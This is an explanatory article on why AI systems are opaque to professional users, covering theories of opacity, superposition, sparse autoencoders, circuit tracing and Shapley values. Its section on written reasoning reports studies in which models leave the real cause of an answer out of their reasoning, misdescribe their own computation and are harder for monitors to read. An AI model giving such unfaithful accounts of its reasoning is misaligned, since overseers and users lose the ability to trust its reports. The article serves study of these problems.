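# Sources of opacity in AI systems as experienced by professional users

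## What opacity is, and to whom an AI system is opaque

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), opacity means that a person cannot find out why a system gave a result or how good its results are. Many writers call this the "black box problem". It most affects professionals who have to act on the result and are responsible for the consequences, such as doctors, judges and loan officers. For example, a radiologist reading a chest scan faces this problem when her software circles a spot on the lung without giving a reason.

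She may lack several kinds of information. She may not know whether the result depended on the spot's edge, its density, or an artefact of the scanner. She may not know whose scans the developers trained the tool on, how they tested it, or who decided which of the training scans showed cancer. The tool circles a spot only when the score it computes passes a threshold, and she may not know what that threshold is or who chose it. The supplier may also have changed the software recently without her knowing. An engineer at the supplier could probably answer some of these questions quickly, but there are others that even the engineer couldn't answer.

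### A relation between a system, a person and a situation

Most later accounts of opacity start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* sets out the two definitions Humphreys gave in 2009. A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's own nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys held that most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

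Under the basic definition, not knowing one element of a process is enough to make it opaque, so nearly every piece of software is opaque to nearly everyone who uses it. San Pedro therefore argues that opacity comes in degrees. A process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and less opaque to the same person after a month of study, though essential opacity limits how much that person can reduce it. This seems right, because a yes-or-no notion would be of little use in a hospital, where the radiologist will never know everything about the tool and has to judge whether she knows enough.

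Humphreys did not say what makes an element relevant. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, proposes that an element is relevant to a person if that person can cite it to explain the output, and uses a bank's loan-risk software to show how much this varies from job to job. The teller who types in the application needs to know that the date of birth goes in year first. The back-office employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A regulator needs to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk, and the engineer needs to know which internal variables lead from input to output. A list of the model's numerical parameters might help the engineer but would do little for the others. Zednik argues that for several of these people, making the system transparent means "looking out" at the features of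 the world that the variables represent, not looking inside the system.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) had already named these roles. "Creators" build or own the system, "operators" give it inputs and receive its outputs, "executors" make the decisions, and "decision-subjects" are affected by those decisions. "Data-subjects" are people whose personal data was used in training, and "examiners" audit the system or investigate it afterwards. The radiologist is usually both operator and executor. The roles are not always easy to assign. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how to classify a doctor who uses AI advice on treatment, since the patient has the final say. They accepted that an examiner, such as the UK's General Medical Council, would hold the doctor responsible for treatment decisions.

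That responsibility is much of what sets professional users apart. A developer can open, rerun and alter the model, and wants to understand it in order to improve it. A loan applicant has no control over the output, and wants to know the reason for a refusal in order to challenge it or do better next time. A professional user, such as a radiologist, typically cannot open the model either, but she has her own evidence about the case (the scan, earlier scans, the patient's history) and can overrule the tool. She may also have to defend her decision later. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) traces the worry about opacity to this human practice of justifying decisions: people who use an AI system should be able to explain the decisions they based on it. The paper is about privacy, and its "users" are mostly people on the receiving end, who bear no responsibility for the output. A radiologist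 may know as little about the system as the patient does, but she is responsible for the report she signs.

### In practice and in principle

More time, better access or more training would remove some opacity. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call this opacity in practice, and they include skilled people among those it affects. A person able to understand how a model works may still fail to do so because it has too many connections, or because the developer retrains it every few weeks and releases a new version before anyone has finished reviewing the old one.

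A system is opaque in principle when nobody, user or developer, can understand it. Wood and Rebera list several possible causes, including internal layers whose meaning humans cannot fully identify and systems that rewrite their own programs while running. Müller has a similar category, "deep opacity", which even an expert making every effort cannot remove. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies Humphreys's idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the grounds that neither their users nor their engineers can currently follow the steps to an output in real time.

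The line between the two is less firm than the terms suggest. Zednik reads Humphreys's "impossible" as a practical limit rather than a logical one, set by time, money and computing power, which better methods of analysis can push back. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* takes much the same view, that opacity is essential only to the extent that a person has no realistic way round the constraints. On this reading, a system that is opaque "in principle" today may not be so later. The radiologist will hardly notice the difference between the two kinds of opacity during a shift, but it matters more to the hospital deciding whether to press the supplier for an answer, since the supplier may not have one.

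### Burrell's three forms

In a much-cited 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell asked why people who receive an algorithm's classification rarely have any "concrete sense of how or why" it was made. She distinguished three causes: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and character of machine learning.

John Danaher's *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), in Philosophical Disquisitions, discusses sources of opacity and possible remedies. Danaher's example of secrecy is PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, which the company guards from competitors and from people who would manipulate the rankings. New laws could require companies to disclose such methods or let public auditors inspect them. Most readers still would not understand the published code because, as Burrell observes, writing for a computer demands an exactness that ordinary writing does not. Education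 is the obvious remedy, and Burrell also suggests training journalists to explain the technical material to the public.

Neither remedy addresses the opacity that comes from machine learning. Burrell describes algorithms that handle "billions or trillions of data examples", each with thousands of properties, and that change their rules as they train. Faraj, Pachidi and Sayegh (2018), in *Working and Organizing in the Age of the Learning Algorithm*, retell a case in which Occupy Wall Street activists accused Twitter of keeping their protest off its list of trending topics. The engineers denied any censorship. They had access to the code and the skill to explain it, but they could not explain why the protest had failed to trend. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) likewise argues that full access to the learning mechanism does not make the learning process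 intelligible.

Suppose the supplier now replaced the radiologist's neural network with a simple score that adds up points for the size of the spot, the shape of its edge and the patient's age. The opacity due to scale would disappear, or nearly so. Much of the opacity due to lack of skill would disappear too, since adding points takes no programming, though she would need some statistics to understand where the point values came from. The supplier could still keep the model secret, because a six-line formula is as easy to withhold as a network with billions of parameters. Danaher also mentions that large teams often assemble ordinary software from older code, and that even experts struggle to work out what it does. A simple model inside a complicated product might therefore remain hard to trace.

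People with something to hide also have a reason to obscure which of these causes applies. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against taking claims that a system is technically inscrutable at face value, because they can help decision-makers avoid accountability. Müller describes a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", even though the bank could find out the reasons, and calls this "shallow opacity".

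### Why this result, and how good is this tool?

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a field study of radiologists in a US hospital, distinguishes two problems that discussions of opacity often conflate. The study focuses on opacity in use, the practical inability to know the reasoning behind a particular result while working with it. For example, a radiologist may be unable to tell why a tool circled a certain spot. The other problem is the inability to evaluate a tool by its methods, its training and validation data, and its measured performance, which a radiologist would need to do to judge how good it is at finding cancer.

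A user can know why an AI tool produced a particular result without knowing how reliable the tool is, or vice versa. If the tool simply circles every spot above a certain width, she knows exactly why it circled a given spot, but not how often such spots turn out to be cancer. A careful trial might establish that the tool is right 94 times in 100 without explaining why it circled that particular spot.

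Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify believing a system's results. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek defend "computational reliabilism" for computer simulations, the position that a reliable process can justify belief in its results even when nobody can follow its steps. *Critical Engagement* argues that reasons are valuable in medicine because doctors improve their practice when they can assess the grounds for an AI judgment, much as they would a colleague's, and revise their own beliefs accordingly.

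A tool's accuracy record alone may not be enough to settle a disputed case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer on 940 of 1,000 scans and a radiologist, working alone, on 900. The tool's answer can change her decision only when the two disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. If she also errs on every scan the tool gets wrong, they disagree on 40 scans and the tool is right on all 40. If they never err on the same scan, they disagree on 160 and the tool is right on 100, or 62.5%. Their overall accuracies are the same in both cases, so she needs to know how often the tool is right when it contradicts her, or to have some reason that helps her judge whether a particular contradiction is correct. This gives some support to *Critical Engagement*, but only if the reasons offered do indicate whether the tool is right.

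How much trust a tool deserves also depends on how good it is. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation, when uncertain and vulnerable, that something or someone will help them achieve their goals. Reliance is behaviour, meaning here that the person acts on the output. An operator may trust an automated system but not rely on it because there is no time to engage it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their examples include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A professional's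 trust has to be calibrated to the case at hand, since a tool may do well on large tumours and badly on small ones. Calibration is also hard to measure. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers test calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions, although the two concepts are distinct.

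### The model or the workplace

Describing opacity as a relation between a system and a person leaves open where it comes from. One view treats it as mainly a property of the model. Along these lines, Wood and Rebera say that small machine-learning models may be transparent because of their limited size and complexity, while sufficiently large ones become practically impossible to understand. On this view, some people can see more than others, but the model limits how much anyone can see.

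The other view holds that the practices of a particular organisation produce opacity. Lebovitz and colleagues assume that technologies and their users continually shape one another through what people do at work. A study of opacity would then examine how long a radiologist has for each scan, whom she may ask about the tool, and whether anyone checks its results against later biopsies. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a related distinction from the philosophy of science between a black box, which is an opaque object, and black boxing, a method in which researchers deliberately ignore details that they think do not matter for their purpose. In this second sense, a professional can black-box a tool that she could have understood.

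The two views predict different results if the hospital installs a simpler model and changes nothing else. If opacity comes from the model, the radiologist should be able to say why the tool circled the spot, at least after someone has shown her the rule. If it comes from practices, not much should change for her as long as she has no time to consult the rule, no test results to look at and nobody to ask.

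Suppose instead that the hospital keeps the old model but changes the work, so that she makes her own reading first, has time to compare it with the tool's, and can consult a record of the tool's past errors. Someone who holds the model view would expect her to cope better, and perhaps to rely on the tool more wisely, but to be no more able to say why it circled this spot. Someone who holds the practice view would expect the opacity itself to shrink, and would expect two departments with the same tool to differ in how opaque they find it. Her reliance could improve under either view, so counting how often she follows the tool would not show which is right. A researcher would have to find out what she can now say about the result in front of her and about how often results like it are right.

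## What inside a trained model resists explanation

If opacity comes mainly from the model, a small enough model should leave little to explain. With invented numbers, the points score that might replace the radiologist's neural network could look like this:

score = 2 × diameter in millimetres + 15 if the edge is irregular + 0.5 × age in years

The tool circles a spot when the score reaches 60. A 12-millimetre spot with an irregular edge, in a patient of 68, scores 24 + 15 + 34 = 73, so the tool circles it.

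The radiologist can do a good deal with this formula. The three contributions add up to the whole score, so she knows that nothing is missing from the account. She can work out what would have changed the result: a smooth edge would have brought the score down to 58, and so would a patient 30 years younger. If she looks again at the scan and decides that the ragged edge is only blur from the patient's breathing, she can take off the 15 points and see that the alert no longer stands. The formula doesn't tell her why an irregular edge is worth 15 points, or how reliable the tool is. But it tells her completely why the tool circled this spot, and she can check it in her head. (Whether busy professionals actually use simple models in this way is a separate question.)

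### What a deep network takes away

A neural network also works by multiplying and adding. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, published in 2023 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but don't know why those operations lead to the behaviour they see.

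The points score uses diameter, edge and age, which radiologists already think about, but the network's quantities have no such names. It starts from the brightness of pixels, 262,144 of them in a 512-by-512 image, and no single pixel means anything for a diagnosis. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the expert labels, and the network comes to represent whatever properties of the image help. One of these properties, which researchers call features, may correspond roughly to "irregular edge", but it comes without a label. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually have to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they have in common.

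The contributions also stop adding up to the output. Suppose a neuron receives a 1 if the spot is large and another 1 if its edge is irregular. It adds the two, subtracts 1 and turns any negative total into zero, so it outputs 1 only when the spot is large and has an irregular edge. Without the irregular edge, the output would fall from 1 to 0, which suggests that the edge accounts for all of it. But the same is true of the size, so the two contributions would add up to 2. Giving each of them half is a convention, and nothing in the network determines whether it is right. Methods that give each input a share of the credit, including those that produce heat maps over an image, have to choose such a convention.

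Depth makes both problems worse. A large network has dozens of layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layers before it. To explain a neuron in the twentieth layer in terms of the original image, a researcher has to work through nineteen layers of unnamed, interacting features. Language models add a further complication, because a result from an early layer can directly affect a much later one. For every token (a word or part of a word), the model keeps a list of thousands of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer takes its inputs from this list and adds its results back into it.

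### More features than room

Researchers who looked at neurons one by one often found that a single neuron responded to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called "polysemantic". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two examples from Dreyer and colleagues (2024), who found that one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. If a neuron in the radiologist's tool responded to both tumours and surgical clips, she would learn little from hearing that it had been active.

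The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions (the separate numbers it uses to store them). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, writes this as m ≫ d, for m features and d dimensions.

The smallest example has three features, A, B and C, and only two neurons. The state of the two neurons is a point on a plane. The network gives each feature an arrow of length 1 and spaces the arrows 120 degrees apart:

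A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To find out whether a feature is present, a later layer multiplies the state by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adds the products. If only A is active, the state is (1, 0). The reading for A is then 1. The reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for C is also −0.5, although neither feature is present. These false readings are called interference. Here they do no harm, because a layer that turns negative numbers into zero will remove them. The trouble starts when features occur together:

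| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and B are both active, each appears at half its proper strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and later layers receive the same signal as they would from an input with none of the features. So the scheme works only if features rarely occur together and the network can tolerate some interference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states. That paper suggests that rare features are therefore good candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference. Larger networks can fit many more arrows at nearly right angles to one another, which keeps the interference between any two of them small. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026)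 describes the typical case as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

The example also shows why single neurons would be hard to interpret. The first neuron holds the first number of each pair, so its value is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C. Because it responds to all three features, it doesn't represent any single one.

But mixed neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose the network had only two features and stored them along the two diagonals of the plane. Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features' directions would be at right angles, so a later layer could read each one without interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses this and noise from training as other possible causes of mixed neurons, and reports that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The cause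 affects how researchers can explain an output. A change of axes will separate the features exactly if the network has only rotated them, but it won't be enough if the network has stored more features than it has dimensions. Researchers then need a method that exploits the rarity of the features.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

The main method of that kind is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the internal states of the first. It turns each state into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the state from that list. Training penalises it for errors in the rebuilt state and for using more than a few entries at once. With enough states from the two-neuron example, it should learn three entries, one for each arrow. Researchers then treat each entry as a feature and name it after the texts or images that activate it.

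In large models, this has revealed a lot that studying neurons alone did not. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, compared the features with individual neurons. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When the researchers inspected random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons by hand, the features were clearly easier to interpret, and the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

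The reconstruction loses information, however. Researchers can insert an autoencoder into a single layer of a language model, so that later layers receive the rebuilt state. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this with one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation based on those features would therefore have described a noticeably worse model than the one people were using. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simpler linear methods.

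It is also unclear whether the features reflect the model or the method used to find them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes. Many transcoder features were copies of single neurons, and only these reappeared when the transcoder was trained from a different random starting point. Many of the features that did not reappear were still interpretable. A professional who wants to know the reason for an output could therefore get two different accounts, both readable, from two researchers analysing the same model.

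A more basic objection is to the assumption that a direction in the model's internal state stands for a concept, and that the distance along it shows how strongly the concept is present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. In a second experiment, two directions each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt found these directions by optimisation, so the model may never use them in ordinary operation. Hewitt doubts that directions found by other methods are any more natural, but accepts that some may behave as the hypothesis says. The experiments are still a good reason to test whether a feature's label holds at more than one strength.

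The radiologist wants to know which active features led to the result, and a list of them would not show this. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find out. They replace parts of the model with transcoders, run a single input through it, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to the ones after it. They discard the weak links, which leaves a graph running from the input to the answer. They test the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

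*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph of the model's internal features led from Dallas to Texas, and from there to Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have responded that way. But the paper reports that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and that even the successful graphs captured a small part of what the model did.

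In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a model's own neurons instead of through a second network that approximates the model. They found that these circuits were as sparse as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders. If this holds widely, researchers no longer have to worry that an explanation describes an imperfect copy of the model, but they still need to be able to understand the neurons.

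### The dispute over single neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes that what is inside a trained model can mostly be explained. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its most famous examples. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

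The essay's best evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. Shrinking the network made its neurons stand for broader categories rather than arbitrary mixtures, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car. If a lack of room caused the mixing, one would expect smaller networks to mix more unrelated things.

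For language models the evidence is more preliminary. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the increase, but so may the definition of a job. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", and Cammarata counts this as a single branching development. With such a broad definition of related jobs, it is hard to know which mixtures would count as arbitrary. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where one draws such lines and how one treats weak activations, and advises against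 relying on the figure too heavily.

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts the neuron's activity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another open model. Using a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since even a vague description would often rule out random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also found that turning off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the layers they studied raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

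Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellows programme, support part of this case in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it added the name "John", though someone looking only at the inputs would call it polysemantic. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were still spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact.

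Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

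In the most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure Tigges and colleagues had measured. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the model Goodfire had tested, Tigges and colleagues reported a required share of 7.8%, but inneratom-ai found 12% after counting a component that the earlier analysis had left untouched.

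These findings are compatible with most of what Cammarata found, because inneratom-ai measured how many neurons matter and had not yet tested whether people can describe them. Linda Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting compression in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Perhaps single neurons are mostly understandable but the model as a whole is not. At one description per second, a person would need about 79 hours to read the descriptions of 286,000 neurons, and that would cover a single token and none of the interactions between neurons. Software could read and summarise the descriptions, but the radiologist would then be relying on the summary.

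### Why written reasoning may leave out the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a way around these difficulties. A lawyer who asks whether a contract clause is enforceable may get several paragraphs of argument and then a conclusion. The lawyer may naturally read the argument as a record of how the model reached that conclusion.

A model's written reasoning need not describe the computation that produced its answer. The model generates this reasoning like any other text, one token at a time, with each token computed across all the layers. The text still has some influence, because the model uses earlier tokens to produce later ones, and on a long problem it may depend on intermediate results it has written down. But it may also have computed an answer internally and then produced an argument that fits it.

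In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, and another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the calculation, it described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but it isn't how the model had added them.

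A model's written reasoning is faithful if it matches the actual cause of its answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a cause themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models a few worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". This pattern and similar biases lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

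In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked each question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they could be fairly confident the hint had caused the change, and they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a lawyer can't take a long, careful argument as a sign that it reports what led to the answer.

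The percentages don't carry over directly to professional work, because the models could easily use the hints without writing anything down, and those models are now old. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models revealed much more when they needed the written steps to complete the task. An engineer may therefore have more reason to trust a long calculation in which each line uses the one before than a paragraph of reasons for preferring one supplier. She can also check the calculation itself, whatever happened inside the model.

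Newer models may need written reasoning less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a technique for identifying the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, and used it to find internal reasoning that did not appear in the output. A lawyer who reads all of a model's written reasoning may therefore still miss a consideration that shaped its conclusion, and many products show her only a summary of that reasoning or none of it.

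### Could the developers give a complete reason?

The strongest argument for treating this kind of opacity as fundamental applies even when developers have every weight, a record of every intermediate number, and unlimited permission to rerun the model. They can then show exactly how the arithmetic led to the output, which is in one sense a complete explanation. But a person cannot use billions of multiplications as a reason. The developers have to shorten the explanation, and a shorter one is acceptable only if what they leave out makes little difference.

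A deep network always has this problem, but the points score never does, because its full calculation is already short. The tools that shorten a network's calculation leave some of it out, as Bushnaq's estimate shows, and even a small omission can change the result when a score is close to the threshold. The developers can't compare their account with the true explanation, because they have no independent copy of it. They can test whether the account predicts the effects of particular changes, but they can't try every change. The features that matter in a given case also may not correspond to any concept people have.

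Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. But the same article describes an experiment that suggests people can learn some new concepts from AI. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters solve puzzles built around concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system. Their performance improved, and their comments suggested that they had grasped at least some of the ideas. It would be impractical, however, to train a radiologist this way for every alert.

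Two of the leading research groups have moved away from trying to understand models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's team in December 2025, describes a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that the team can solve directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey gives the urgency of present safety problems as a reason for the shift. These changes do not prove that complete understanding is impossible, since a team may postpone a goal that it still considers reachable.

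The argument also requires more of an explanation than people usually expect. A physicist can explain why a tyre is harder on a hot day without tracking individual air molecules. Similarly, the radiologist might be satisfied to know that the tool would not have circled the spot if its edge had been smooth. But the physicist has a well-tested theory of when individual molecules can be ignored, and interpretability researchers have nothing comparable for neural networks. So even the developers of a large model cannot currently give a complete and usable reason for most of its outputs. The evidence doesn't establish that they never will, and if Cammarata is right about the neurons, they are closer than many researchers thought.

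### What the methods could tell a professional about one output

A partial reason can still be useful. Suppose a trace of the radiologist's tool showed that a feature for chest drains had contributed strongly to an alert. Doctors insert a drain after they have found a problem, so the tool might be responding to an earlier diagnosis rather than to the spot. Knowing this would help her much as the formula did when she discounted the blurred edge. She could not subtract the feature's contribution, because it interacts with other features, but someone with access to the model could suppress the feature, rerun the scan and tell her whether the alert remained.

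A similar trace might show a lawyer that the client's preferred answer, mentioned in passing in the question, had affected the conclusion. It might show an engineer that the model had treated a load in pounds as one in kilograms. Each of these imagined traces would give the professional something definite to check. A trace with nothing suspicious would be much weaker evidence, because the method may explain only part of the computation and miss the effect of the drain, the client's wishes or the wrong unit.

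So far, researchers have tested these methods mostly on developers' and auditors' tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour hidden in deliberately altered models. Such an auditor studies what a model tends to do over many inputs, whereas a doctor has to decide about one patient.

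Some work comes closer to professional fields. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) applies the approach to language models for clinical neuroscience. Its emphasis on stability is sensible because learned features can vary a lot between training runs. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an investor's interview with Goodfire's chief executive, mentions work with the Arc Institute on models of DNA. Scientists using those models can follow up a surprising feature with months of experiments, whereas a radiologist has a few minutes. She also cannot run a trace herself, because it requires access to the model's internals, which only the supplier has in most commercial products.

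## Whether explanations of an output help professionals judge it

A professional who can't inspect a model may still get an explanation with its output. The software might list the inputs that counted most, highlight part of an image, show similar past cases or add a paragraph of reasons. These explanations are called post hoc because the software generates them after the model has produced its output. Ideally, a radiologist who sees why the tool circled a spot will accept the alert when the reason is good and reject it when the reason is bad. Researchers have tested this on doctors, sonographers, optometrists and others, with mostly disappointing results.

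### Shapley values

When inputs interact, how credit is divided among them depends on a convention. For tables of patient data, the usual convention is the Shapley value, from game theory. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that studies in that field now routinely report a version called SHAP.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of serious bleeding from two inputs. Input A is that her kidneys work poorly, and input B is that she takes a blood thinner that the kidneys have to clear from the body. With invented numbers, the model predicts a risk of 10% when given neither input, 20% when given only A, 14% when given only B, and 40% when given both. The method has to divide the 30-point increase from 10% to 40% between A and B.

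The software calculates Shapley values by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each input adds. If A comes first, A adds 10 points (from 10% to 20%) and B adds 20 (from 20% to 40%). If B comes first, B adds 4 points and A adds 26. So A gets (10 + 26) / 2 = 18 points and B gets (20 + 4) / 2 = 12. Shapley values always add up to the whole difference, which here is 30 points. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion combinations of known and unknown inputs, so the software often has to estimate the values.

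The doctor sees a chart with a bar of 18 and a bar of 12. She could easily read it as saying that the kidneys add 18 points and the drug adds 12, whatever else is true of the patient. In fact A adds only 10 points by itself and B only 4. The other 16 points arise from the combination, and the method has given half of them to each input. A model with no interaction at all would produce the same chart:

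| What the model knows | Risk, with interaction | Risk, without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 20% | 28% |
| B only | 14% | 22% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| Credit to A | 18 points | 18 points |
| Credit to B | 12 points | 12 points |

Those 16 points may be what the doctor most needs to know. The drug is fairly safe for most people but dangerous for this patient, because her kidneys can't clear it. The doctor can change the drug today, though she can't repair the kidneys. The drug doubles the predicted risk for a patient with poor kidneys, yet it has the smaller bar. Some software can report interactions separately, but the usual chart has one bar for each input.

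The chart also doesn't show how far the risk would fall if she stopped the drug. Software typically leaves an input out by averaging over the values that other patients have, so leaving out the drug treats her use of it as unknown, which is different from her not taking it. The model also learned only which patients tended to bleed. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* warns that post hoc explanations approximate the model and do not describe causes.

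### Surrogates, heat maps, similar cases and written reasons

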